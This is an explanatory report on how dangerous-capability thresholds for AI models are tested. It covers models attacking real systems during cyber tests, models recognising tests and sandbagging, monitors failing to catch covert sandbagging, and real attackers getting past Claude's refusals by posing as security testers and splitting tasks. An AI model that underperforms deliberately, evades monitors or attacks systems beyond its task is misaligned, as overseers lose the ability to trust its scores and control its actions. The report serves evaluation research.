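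Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cyber tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment, unlike in AISI's most serious case.

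### The cost of realistic tests

Permissive conditions were meant to bring out the models' full ability, and they revealed something that a closed range would have missed. But an evaluator can't justify exposing strangers to an attack to get a more accurate score. AISI now requires a specific reason for internet access and is building finer controls over what agents can reach. It is also adding checks that each task can be solved within the rules and monitoring that can block actions during a test.

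Some of these controls will make the tests less realistic, since an agent that can reach only approved sites has fewer options than a human attacker. This loss of realism may be small if evaluators can supply the tools an attacker would normally download.

Adding defenders doesn't create the same conflict, because evaluators can put patched systems, alarms and a security team inside a closed network without putting anyone outside it at risk. Similarly, participants in the laboratory trial practised the relevant skills on a harmless virus. Both kinds of realism could make scores more informative, and they mainly require money and time.

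METR's essay puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million, which is within its estimated range for well-known biology benchmarks ($0.4 million to $2.9 million). Time is a bigger problem, because the trial took a team of four more than a year, while a developer may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The essay therefore suggests running trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on every model.

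This would work for a closed model, because the developer can strengthen the safeguards if a later trial finds more uplift than expected. A developer planning to publish a model's weights has to get the realistic evidence before release or leave a larger safety buffer.

Simulations can also help evaluators study the behaviour behind the July incident without repeating it. In September, AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models. These tests are much safer for outsiders, but a model that recognises the simulation may behave differently on the real internet.

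## Can the score be trusted if the model recognises the test?

Leading models can often tell a test from real use, but there is little evidence that this has lowered their scores on dangerous-capability tests. If a model did underperform on purpose, evaluators would probably struggle to notice. They would have a better chance of recovering the hidden ability, because in most experiments a little training on the tested task has restored it. A developer that doubts a low score should therefore train the model on similar tasks, test it again, and use the new score to judge whether it has reached the threshold.

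### Sandbagging, caution and recognition

When a model sandbags, the evaluator can't tell how far its capability score has fallen, because a deliberate mistake can look like an honest one. Even a helpful-only model may remain reluctant to do dangerous tasks, which Josh Clymer's essay for Redwood Research calls harm aversion. This reluctance also lowers the score but is usually easier to find. It probably affects many kinds of harmful request, so a developer can remove most of it by including some of them in the helpful-only training. Sandbagging might affect only a few important tests, so general training could miss it.

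Recognising a test changes the score only if the model behaves differently as a result. Sandbagging lowers the score, but a model can also raise it by exploiting a flaw in the test. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, a model had to predict which of five proteins would bind to a target. The instructions didn't reveal that only one would, but some interim versions of the model worked this out from a label in the test software. OpenAI retired the test partly because of this flaw.

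A model may behave well on a propensity test only because it expects someone to check, even if its capability scores are accurate.

### How often do current models recognise tests?

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell tests from real use. Each model saw 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The study measured how often a model rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, where guessing would give 50%. The results ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

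These figures are closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues found that models also mislabelled real coding sessions as tests in about half of their answers. A model that held back whenever it suspected a test would therefore hold back in a lot of real work too, and its users would probably notice.

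Developers and outside evaluators also look for unprompted signs that a model recognises a test, usually by searching its written reasoning for comments about being tested. The figures below for OpenAI's models come from OpenAI's report on Astra, and the figure for Mythos Preview comes from *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings.

| Model | Setting | Evidence | Share with signs of awareness |
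|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research's deception and sabotage tests, very high reasoning effort | Written reasoning | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same tests and effort | Written reasoning | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same tests, maximum effort | Written reasoning | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated coding work at OpenAI | Written reasoning | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding work at OpenAI | Written reasoning | 9.6% |
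| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's main behavioural tests | Internal activations | About 29% |

Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Counting these mentions gives only a minimum for how often a model recognises a test, since it can do so without writing it down. The share of recognition that goes unwritten may be growing. AISI estimates that, without writing any reasoning, Astra can solve mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

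All the rates in the table come from tests of behaviour, where a model's awareness of being tested can clearly affect the results. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment that suppressed this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios designed to tempt it. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, partly because Astra so often mentioned being tested. An outside evaluator declined for a similar reason to issue an alignment assessment of another model, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026).

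Test awareness doesn't explain every good result, though. In OpenAI's simulation of coding work, Astra was 53% less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to do things that a user would strongly object to. When OpenAI left out the cases where either model mentioned a test, the reduction was 57%.

A model can also behave worse because it thinks its environment is simulated. In AISI's simulated cyber tests, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, but AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions. The result would be less worrying if Astra attacked only when it correctly recognised a simulation, but in earlier incidents other developers' models attacked real systems after wrongly describing them as simulated.

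### Has awareness lowered capability scores?

OpenAI gives no awareness rates for Astra's biology, cyber or AI research tests, so the high rates in Apollo's tests don't show that Astra's scores in those areas are too low. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging. This is somewhat reassuring, but only if the monitoring would have caught sandbagging.

OpenAI tested its monitoring by telling models to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on 400 questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9% for both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, a monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The first layer of the monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice caught almost none from either model. OpenAI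 concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

The experiment shows that a developer can't treat the absence of alarms as strong evidence that a model didn't sandbag, though it doesn't show that Astra sandbags without instructions.

Evaluators can also suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and ask the same questions again. If the score rises, the model's awareness of the test probably lowered the original score. Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind on Claude Opus 4.6 that included biology questions.

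Developers can also look for scores that fall below the trend from earlier models, as Clymer suggests. On the protein-binding test that OpenAI retired, Astra scored 0%, compared with 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's helpful-only version also scored 0%, so ordinary refusals are an unlikely explanation. A drop like this is a good reason to look closer, but it is weak evidence of sandbagging because a flawed test on which every model does badly can easily produce one.

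### Models built to underperform

The simplest way to study sandbagging is to instruct a model to do it. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues told a model to give wrong answers when correct ones might provide dangerous information. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, the model complied, although it readily gave the right answers under other instructions. In another experiment the critique describes, researchers told a model that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. The model's score fell, and it explained why in its written reasoning. These experiments show that models can underperform selectively, but they don't show how to recover the hidden ability when there is no instruction to remove.

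In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The researchers knew how much ability was hidden because they could measure the score with the password. They then tried to recover that ability without the password.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing exercise in which AISI and its collaborators used the same idea. A red team working against the test prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, Cedar on many tasks and Oak only on hacking exercises. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on what.

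Both studies found that training on correct examples recovered most of the hidden ability:

| Study | Task | Correct examples needed | Hidden ability recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt and colleagues | Writing code and solving mathematics problems | Often one | Most |
| Greenblatt and colleagues | Finding mistakes in code | A few | Some, but well short of the score with the password |
| Greenblatt and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | A few hundred | Most |
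| Taylor and colleagues | Cedar's tasks | One per task | All |
| Taylor and colleagues | Oak's hacking exercises | One | All |

One long worked solution contains much more information than the letter of a correct multiple-choice answer, which may be why the multiple-choice test needed so many more examples.

Prompting was much less reliable. In the auditing exercise, different prompts raised Oak's hacking score by 8 points, but Cedar improved less than some honest models did. *The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues, compared worked examples in the prompt, training against refusals, and training on correct answers. *Exploration Hacking* (2026), by Jang, Falck and colleagues, reports that training methods generally worked best. But Taylor and colleagues found that training against refusals recovered nothing from either sandbagging model, so a helpful-only version of a model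 can still hide what it can do.

Models that learn to underperform in other ways may be harder to unlock. A model with its own reasons for sandbagging might follow a more complicated rule than a password. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models with the password from the start, instead of adding it later, recovery took two to four times as many examples, though still a small number.

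### Detection was harder than recovery

In the first round of the auditing exercise, the blue team had 160 hours of work to examine the five models but could not train them. It judged only Oak correctly, as a sandbagger. It accused all three honest models and cleared Cedar, which was also sandbagging, writing that "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". One of the honest models was a copy of a small model the team already trusted, disguised to look larger. The team gave it a 95% chance of sandbagging, though the rules of the game encouraged extreme figures.

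The blue team also used probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activations. The probes correctly pointed to Cedar in many tests. But they also reacted to harmless quirks the red team had added to other models, and the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

In the second round, the team had another 80 hours and could train the models. Cedar's scores rose sharply after training on one example, so the team caught it. The team also cleared one honest model, but it ran out of time to train on the hacking exercises and became less suspicious of Oak. Two of its five judgements were correct. Later analysis showed that training on a single example would have raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points, probably enough to expose it.

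Even with more time, the team would have had trouble with false alarms, because training can also raise an honest model's score. One honest model gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions after training on one example. The size of a gain can also mislead. Oak improved by only 13 points with its password, less than it gained from training, so training had done more than remove the sandbagging. The team also kept whichever stage of training gave the best score, which tends to raise the result for any model.

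The exercise may make detection look harder than it would be with current models. The red team trained the sandbagging in directly, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing, where a monitor might see it. In an easier practice game, the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models and accused no honest ones. The two games together involved only ten models and one blue team, which is too few to estimate a general detection rate.

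### When training should work

Clymer's Redwood Research essay argues that training a model on a particular task should remove underperformance on that task. If the model holds back during training and does worse as a result, training should gradually replace that behaviour with better work. This argument depends on two conditions.

**The model must also underperform on the training tasks.** Suppose an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five chosen at random and tests it on the rest. If the model sandbags on only one task, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test set and the training never addresses it. In the experiments, training on one task improved Cedar's performance on others, but training on unrelated tasks didn't reliably help with narrow sandbagging like Oak's. When Greenblatt and colleagues had locked several subjects, examples from one usually unlocked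 the rest, but examples from a subject they had never locked did little.

**Better work must earn more reward.** This fails if graders can't tell good work from mediocre work. Training on examples has a similar problem if the examples are worse than what the model could produce itself. When Greenblatt and colleagues used examples from a weaker model, the locked models often stayed far below their real ability. They pointed out that Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for weapons and cyber capabilities were less conclusive because Anthropic had first trained it on examples from an earlier Claude.

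The second condition is harder to meet for the most capable models. The blue team trained its models on solutions from a much stronger one, but the developer of the world's best model has no stronger model to copy. People can partly make up for this by working longer. Clymer notes that someone could spend a week preparing an example of work that an agent does in five minutes. The problem is smaller for cyber tests than for biology tests, because success in cyber tests is easier to check.

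Reinforcement learning does not need examples, but it can only reward good answers that the model sometimes gives. In tests by Greenblatt and colleagues, it recovered most of the hidden coding ability but did much worse in mathematics, where the locked models rarely produced a correct solution to reward. Jang and colleagues found in April 2026 that reinforcement learning can also fail when a model resists it, although training on good examples quickly recovered the ability.

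### What should a threshold do with the doubt?

If OpenAI can't overcome a model's sandbagging, it falls back on a conservative upper bound on the model's score. For refusals, it gets this bound by counting them as correct. But with sandbagging, any wrong answer might be deliberate, and counting every wrong answer as correct would give every model 100%. A useful bound therefore has to come from other evidence.

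The score after training is usually the best available substitute. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a short-term remedy, though it doesn't reliably show which models were sandbagging. A developer doesn't need to know this to apply a threshold. If a few examples raise a model's score from 42% to 56% and the threshold is 50%, the developer should treat the model as having crossed it, because it needed very little help to get there, whether it had been sandbagging or the examples taught it something new.

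This approach will sometimes lead to stronger safeguards than a model needs, especially for a closed model whose users can't retrain it. Evaluators can limit the problem by testing on tasks that the examples don't solve directly. In the auditing exercise, one example raised most models' scores at noughts and crosses to nearly 100%, because the opponent always made the same moves and the models could win by repeating the example game.

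Without good examples or reliable marking, a low score shouldn't be enough to rule out a capability. The developer can check whether the model does better at similar tasks in ordinary use, or whether its score is oddly low compared with earlier models. If these checks raise a specific suspicion that the developer can't resolve, the developer should act as if the model may have crossed the threshold, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. A general worry that any model might sandbag isn't enough reason to do this, because it would mean treating every model as if it may have crossed every threshold.

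Developers should also keep a copy of the model from before the training, because training can remove the evidence that the model was hiding its abilities on purpose but leave the reason for that behaviour unchanged. A model that does this may be unsafe to use as an agent, whatever its score.

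## Which conditions should a threshold assume if it is to predict real harm?

The right test conditions depend on who could cause the harm. A test that simulates a casual chatbot user is a poor guide to what a spy agency could do with the same model. Conditions also have to be more adversarial when anyone can download the model than when it is available only through a monitored service.

Most writers on this question recommend one of three rules: assume the worst case, test the system as deployed, or match the test conditions to each threat. Matching is the best general rule, although it lets a developer choose a convenient attacker to test against. For open-weight models, and for models that might cause harm on their own, matching leads to nearly the same test as assuming the worst case.

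### Adding up the attackers

A simple model makes the three rules easier to compare. Sort the possible attackers into kinds, and multiply the number of each kind (N) by the chance that one of them succeeds (p). If every success does the same damage, expected harm is proportional to

N₁p₁ + N₂p₂ + N₃p₃ + …

In an invented example covering one model over one year, safeguards cut a casual attacker's chance of success a hundredfold and a persistent attacker's tenfold, but don't slow down a well-resourced team.

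| Kind of attacker | Number | Chance each succeeds | Expected successes | Expected successes with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Persistent | 50 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Well-resourced | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 0.3 | 0.111 |

A test that imitates only casual use would find a third of the harm. With safeguards on, the same test would show a 99% reduction in harm, but total harm falls by only 63%. Two attackers cause about nine-tenths of the harm that remains.

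The answer also depends heavily on the number of well-resourced attackers. With six instead of two, the total with safeguards would be 0.311, higher than the original mix's 0.3 without safeguards. The groups can also affect each other. If a well-resourced team publishes a jailbreak that anyone can use, the other attackers regain the chances they had without safeguards, and the total for the original mix returns to 0.3.

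Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, built a more detailed model for novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. They calculate expected damage by multiplying the expected number of attempts, the damage per success and the average chance of success. The chance of success depends on how long a novice keeps trying, and safeguards lower it by using up that time.

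Suppose a novice needs answers to 200 dangerous requests and can make 10 a day. Without safeguards, this takes 20 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice needs 80 days to reach the same chance of success. If 30% of novices would persist for 20 days but only 3% for 80, the safeguards stop nine out of ten of those who would otherwise have gotten all 200 answers.

Clymer and colleagues then subtract the risk that would exist without the AI model, since some people would try to cause harm anyway. They describe the result as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. The toy model still shows which inputs a developer has to estimate, and a benchmark score supplies only part of one of them.

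### Assume the worst case

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, come closest to this rule. They want regulators to halt development when a developer can't justify the assumptions behind its tests, even if no test has found a danger. *Safety Cases* (2024) supports a milder version, in which an argument that a model is incapable of harm needs a large margin because someone may later improve the model with better scaffolding. A weak older model such as GPT-2 has that margin, but current models often don't.

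The case for assuming adversarial conditions is strongest for open-weight models because, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out, nobody can recall them once they are released. Tests are also better at finding danger than at ruling it out, as the machine learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites his testimony and Anthropic's admission that it couldn't confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes.

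The main objection to worst-case tests is that they exaggerate expected harm. In the invented example, assuming that all 1,052 attackers have the same 5% chance of success as the two best-resourced would raise the expected number of successes from 0.3 to about 53. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations this conservative may "cry wolf" and burden companies for no benefit. They also burden users. Claude Fable 5, for instance, restricts many biology questions that have both peaceful and harmful uses, because Anthropic can no longer be sure that its best models are below the level of concern.

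The worst case is also unclear. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts can't list all the catastrophes that AI might contribute to, so they can't assign probabilities to the full set. A "worst case" is then only the worst one that somebody has thought of. People also disagree about how bad the likely cases are. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that extremists will use AI opportunistically, with results that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

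Defenders of the rule can answer that crossing a threshold usually leads to stronger safeguards rather than a ban, so a false alarm does less harm than the objection suggests. They can also limit the worst case by specifying the attacker's budget, as OpenAI did when it assumed an attacker with a seven-figure sum to retrain gpt-oss. The test then covers the worst that this attacker could do, and the developer has to defend the choice of attacker. This is a good answer for an irreversible release, but a weaker one for a commercial service, where the developer can watch what happens and tighten the safeguards later.

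### Judge the system as people meet it

People outside the developer normally use a model with refusals, filters and account checks, not a helpful-only version. Whether harm follows depends on these safeguards and on the institutions around them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore holds that evaluators must assess several aspects of capability in the context of deployment.

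Singhal (2026) goes further in *The Conscience Fallacy*, arguing that safety belongs to the whole deployed system, including its users. Singhal compares a dangerous model to a gun. Locking the gun in a safe makes it secure, but a society's safety from guns also depends on its laws, training and norms. By this standard, even a perfect score on a refusal test wouldn't establish safety.

A model's willingness to help can change a lot while its knowledge stays the same, and a capability test would miss that change. *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot by the counterterrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism, which graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models. When the user claimed to be a researcher instead of stating a harmful purpose, the share of requests that models complied with rose from 17% to 42%. In 15% of answers, the model warned that the request was dangerous and then supplied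 the content anyway. Two models without their safety training complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

Evaluators can test safeguards only against attacks they know about, and the pilot left out most of those. Each test was one prompt with no jailbreak and no follow-up, so the results are a lower bound on what a persistent user could get.

Clymer and colleagues reply with a method that builds on AISI's proposed five-step process for evaluating safeguards. The developer keeps a red team working after release, lets it search the internet and black markets for new jailbreaks, and fixes the safeguards or restricts access before the estimated risk crosses a limit. In one simulation with example inputs, a developer that could respond within a month of a universal jailbreak appearing would be in time, because novices needed three months to make enough progress for the risk to reach the limit.

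This answers the objection for slow harms and models that the developer can withdraw. Clymer and colleagues accept that this answer doesn't work when someone can do great damage with a few requests or within a few days. The simulation also assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak becomes well known.

### Match the test to each threat

Zhang argues that developers should describe the attacker before they design the test. The profile would cover technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* takes a partly similar approach. The institute tests models at the upper limit of their abilities, but also uses elicitation to estimate what attackers with different skills and computing power could achieve.

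*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, specifies the attacker it assumes. This person has general scientific literacy but no expertise in the field, can question a commercial model repeatedly, and has no laboratory. Readers therefore know that the score doesn't cover trained virologists or people who retrain open-weight models.

The result can depend on which attacker the test assumes. Zhang asks whether five attempts at a task or a hundred better represent an attacker's resources. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% with five attempts and 87% with a hundred. Whether a model crosses a threshold between those figures would therefore depend on a guess about how many attempts an attacker would make.

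In practice the developer makes that guess, and a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to assume a weak attacker. This is the best objection to matching. Singhal similarly objects that safety frameworks in general let the company whose conduct is in question decide which risks are tolerable.

Zhang collected every description of an attacker in twelve developers' safety policies, as of April 2026, for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some are quite specific. Magic, a coding company, describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Microsoft refers to a "low-skilled actor" without saying what skills that person lacks. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, outside graders gave one developer 75% for matching its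 elicitation to likely attackers, but wanted more detail on which attackers would use which methods.

Zhang proposes fixing the attacker's profile in advance, much as medical researchers register how they will analyse a trial. This would stop a developer from switching to a weaker attacker after seeing a bad score, but the developer could still choose a weak one at the start, so somebody else needs to set a minimum. The EU Code partly does this by requiring state-of-the-art elicitation whichever attacker the developer assumes. It would also help to have outside experts review the developer's assumptions, as Barnett and Thiergart propose.

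With that addition, matching is better than the other two rules because it can include the worst case where that case is plausible and count the safeguards that the attacker actually faces.

### What attackers did in 2025 and 2026

Misuse that companies have documented gives a partial check on these arguments. The best-known case is from mid-September 2025, when Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group attacked about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps.

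The group used Anthropic's commercial product, mostly with standard open-source hacking tools. To get past Claude's refusals, its members claimed to work for security companies testing their clients' defences. They also broke the attacks into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. This jailbreak didn't involve a cipher, an automated search or any retraining.

Anthropic had correctly predicted that such abilities would keep developing, but they did so at scale faster than it expected. During the campaign, Claude sometimes claimed to have stolen passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. Benchmarks with automatic marking can hide this weakness.

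Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Four of them illustrate the range of access:

| Operation | Access to Claude | Way past the safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| French-speaking hacktivist attacking European political groups | Stolen API keys (credentials that let software use a model) | Mixed its requests with those of the keys' owners | Took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform |
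| Iranian group spying on people in Iran | Free accounts | Split the work into harmless-looking requests | Built and tested spyware |
| Weapons developers in Yemen | Claude Code | Hid the purpose and split work between sessions | Test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success |
| Russian freelancers building a drone swarm | Accounts reached through rented servers | Hid their location | Loaded code onto real control boards |

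In the Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious direct requests, so a standard refusal test would have given a reassuring result. The safeguards did worse when the same people split the work into smaller sessions. A test of the deployed system has to include this tactic, which takes patience more than technical skill.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About 80% of these attackers used Claude Code. The share rated medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain some of the rise. The risk scores combine the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the possible impact, but they don't predict whether an attack would succeed.

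An attacker's technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score (r = 0.28), which is a problem, at least in cybersecurity, for attacker profiles that rely heavily on skill. The espionage group used 30 known attack techniques, compared with a median of 16, but some low-risk attackers used more than 30. The group's scaffolding set it apart by letting Claude carry out one step after another. A test of separate hacking skills would have missed this, but a cooperative test with good scaffolding on a practice network would have come much closer to detecting it.

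Only 54 of the 832 attackers used a model to move from machine to machine inside a network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56, compared with 47 for all the attackers. Most attackers used AI to prepare attacks, so a test of complete attacks wouldn't measure the most common kind of help.

None of the malicious cyber activity in the September report involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. This is some evidence that safeguards and restricted access work, but Fable 5 was generally available for only part of the period. One Russian-speaking group tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

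### Misuse that companies can't see

These cases make commercial services look like the main route for misuse, but a company mostly sees misuse of its own service. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer doesn't appear in Anthropic's records. A few cases partly reveal this kind of use. A Chinese developer of electronic warfare software connected the software to a model on an internal network. A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished platform ran entirely on local models, so banning the consultant's account didn't affect it.

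Terrorism records draw on more sources. Tech Against Terrorism has counted more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave operational help. They involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The count doesn't show how many of these would have happened without AI. It also mostly covers a different danger from company thresholds, which concern thousands of casualties. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, treats a major attack using cyber, biological or chemical means as still to come. It makes nine predictions about the first such attack, which will eventually provide a better test of these assessments.

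### Biology has almost no record

For biological weapons, there is hardly any evidence of real harm to check a threshold against. Anthropic's September report describes five cases that raised concern, and the company believes no other company had published evidence of this kind. The people involved were working scientists. Anthropic doesn't claim they meant any harm or treat the cases as evidence that Claude is contributing to an imminent biological threat.

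The cases are still informative about access. In one, a platform for life scientists hid its users' location and, when Claude would refuse a request, sent it to a more permissive model instead. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. In another, a researcher working on avian influenza exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but could use only two of Anthropic's weakest models for the work because of the biology classifiers on stronger ones. Anthropic judged that the help was limited and mostly clerical.

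The strongest evidence about test conditions comes from two projects on toxins, which Anthropic's classifier mostly did not block. The classifier was working as intended, because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from getting information about known weapons, and these users were experts working on new compounds with possible medical uses. Tests had found that older models such as Claude Opus 4 were far from being able to help sophisticated users with dangerous research. Anthropic no longer gives that assurance for its current models.

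Anthropic designed its safeguards to stop novices, but the people it identified were experts. A biology threshold based only on novices is therefore incomplete. This doesn't prove that experts are now the greater danger, since careful novices may have gone unnoticed and experts can do much of this work without AI.

For the attacker-mix model, the cyber record gives at least a rough idea of how many people attempt attacks and what they do. In biology, the number of attackers and their chance of success are largely guesses, so a larger safety buffer makes sense there, even though the evidence of actual harm is weaker.

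### What each kind of threshold needs

| Danger | Who to assume | What to test | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse through a service | Outsiders working against the safeguards, including experts and people with stolen accounts | The model without refusals, then the full system under attack | Before release and continuously afterwards |
| Open release | A skilled team that retrains the model and shares the result | The retrained model with tools | Before release, with a large buffer |
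| Theft | Groups that can steal the weights, and anyone they share them with | The retrained model, and the developer's security | Before a model worth stealing exists |
| AI research inside a laboratory | The developer's own staff, working with the model | The best internal system on real research | During development |
| A model's own harmful action | The model, possibly working against the test | Its full ability, and its behaviour under pressure | Before internal use, and after important changes |

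For misuse through a service, the red team attacking the safeguards should split tasks between sessions, use several accounts and send refused requests to other models, because real attackers do all three. Clymer and colleagues suggest separately testing how long an account ban delays an attacker. Judging by Anthropic's cases, the delay is sometimes only a few days, and an attacker with a supply of stolen keys may be delayed even less.

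If the service places fewer restrictions on approved experts, evaluators also have to test whether the wrong people can get approved. Anthropic concluded from its toxin cases that filters alone can't distinguish a dangerous project from a beneficial one, and that it should offer its strongest biology capabilities only to verified users.

When a model's weights will be released, the hosted version is the wrong thing to test, because people can retrain the weights. *Guardrails Under Test* gives the example of Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot AI published on 27 July 2026. British and American government evaluators had tested the hosted model on a 32-step attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American systems. But nobody outside the company knew what Kimi K3 could do after retraining. Zhang found that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have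 mostly published no description of the attackers they worry about.

Theft calls for the same capability test as open release, but with fewer attackers assumed at first. Google DeepMind argues in its 2025 framework that the people who would gain most from help with biological weapons are unlikely to be able to steal a well-protected model. This argument holds only if the thieves don't share the weights. In the invented example, publishing the weights would raise expected successes from 0.111 to at least 0.3. A 5% chance of publication adds only about 0.009, but a deliberate open release makes publication certain.

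An attacker may not need to steal a model's weights to copy its dangerous capabilities. Anthropic says it has disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories that used Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic's research supports the finding of Kaunismaa and colleagues that training on such answers can make another model more dangerous, even when few of them concern biology or cybersecurity. A threshold for theft should therefore count mass copying of answers as well as break-ins.

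For AI research, jailbreak tests are mostly irrelevant because no outsider has to get past safeguards, and the timing of tests matters more. Barnett and Thiergart point out that warning tests work only if a model shows early signs well before it has the dangerous ability. If a developer tests each time training compute doubles, but a model goes from the first warning sign to the dangerous level within one doubling, the next test comes too late. Nobody can yet predict the gap between the warning sign and the dangerous level, which is a good reason to test often and to act on forecasts.

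When the concern is the model's own action, the estimate uses the number of times people run the model instead of the number of attackers. Suppose a company runs a model a million times a year, the model tries something harmful once in 100,000 runs, and a tenth of those attempts succeed. That gives an average of one successful attempt a year.

*PropensityBench* (2025) treats the model itself as the attacker. It gives a model simulated tools with dangerous uses and measures how often it breaks safety rules under pressure to finish a task. This estimates how often a model might attempt harm, but whether it would succeed depends on its capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart want evaluators to get close to the true limit of those capabilities, because there is no human attacker whose skill would set a lower standard. Since nobody can yet show that a test has reached that limit, a developer has to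 act on a lower score than it would for misuse, and limit what the model can access during testing.

These tests should also record who gave the model its goal and its tools. Singhal objects that descriptions of a model "going rogue" tend to leave those people out. OpenAI's framework covers both a model that copies itself on its own initiative and one that does so because somebody told it to. The ability is the same, but the first case calls for testing the model's behaviour and the second for testing whether the safeguards would stop the person giving the order.
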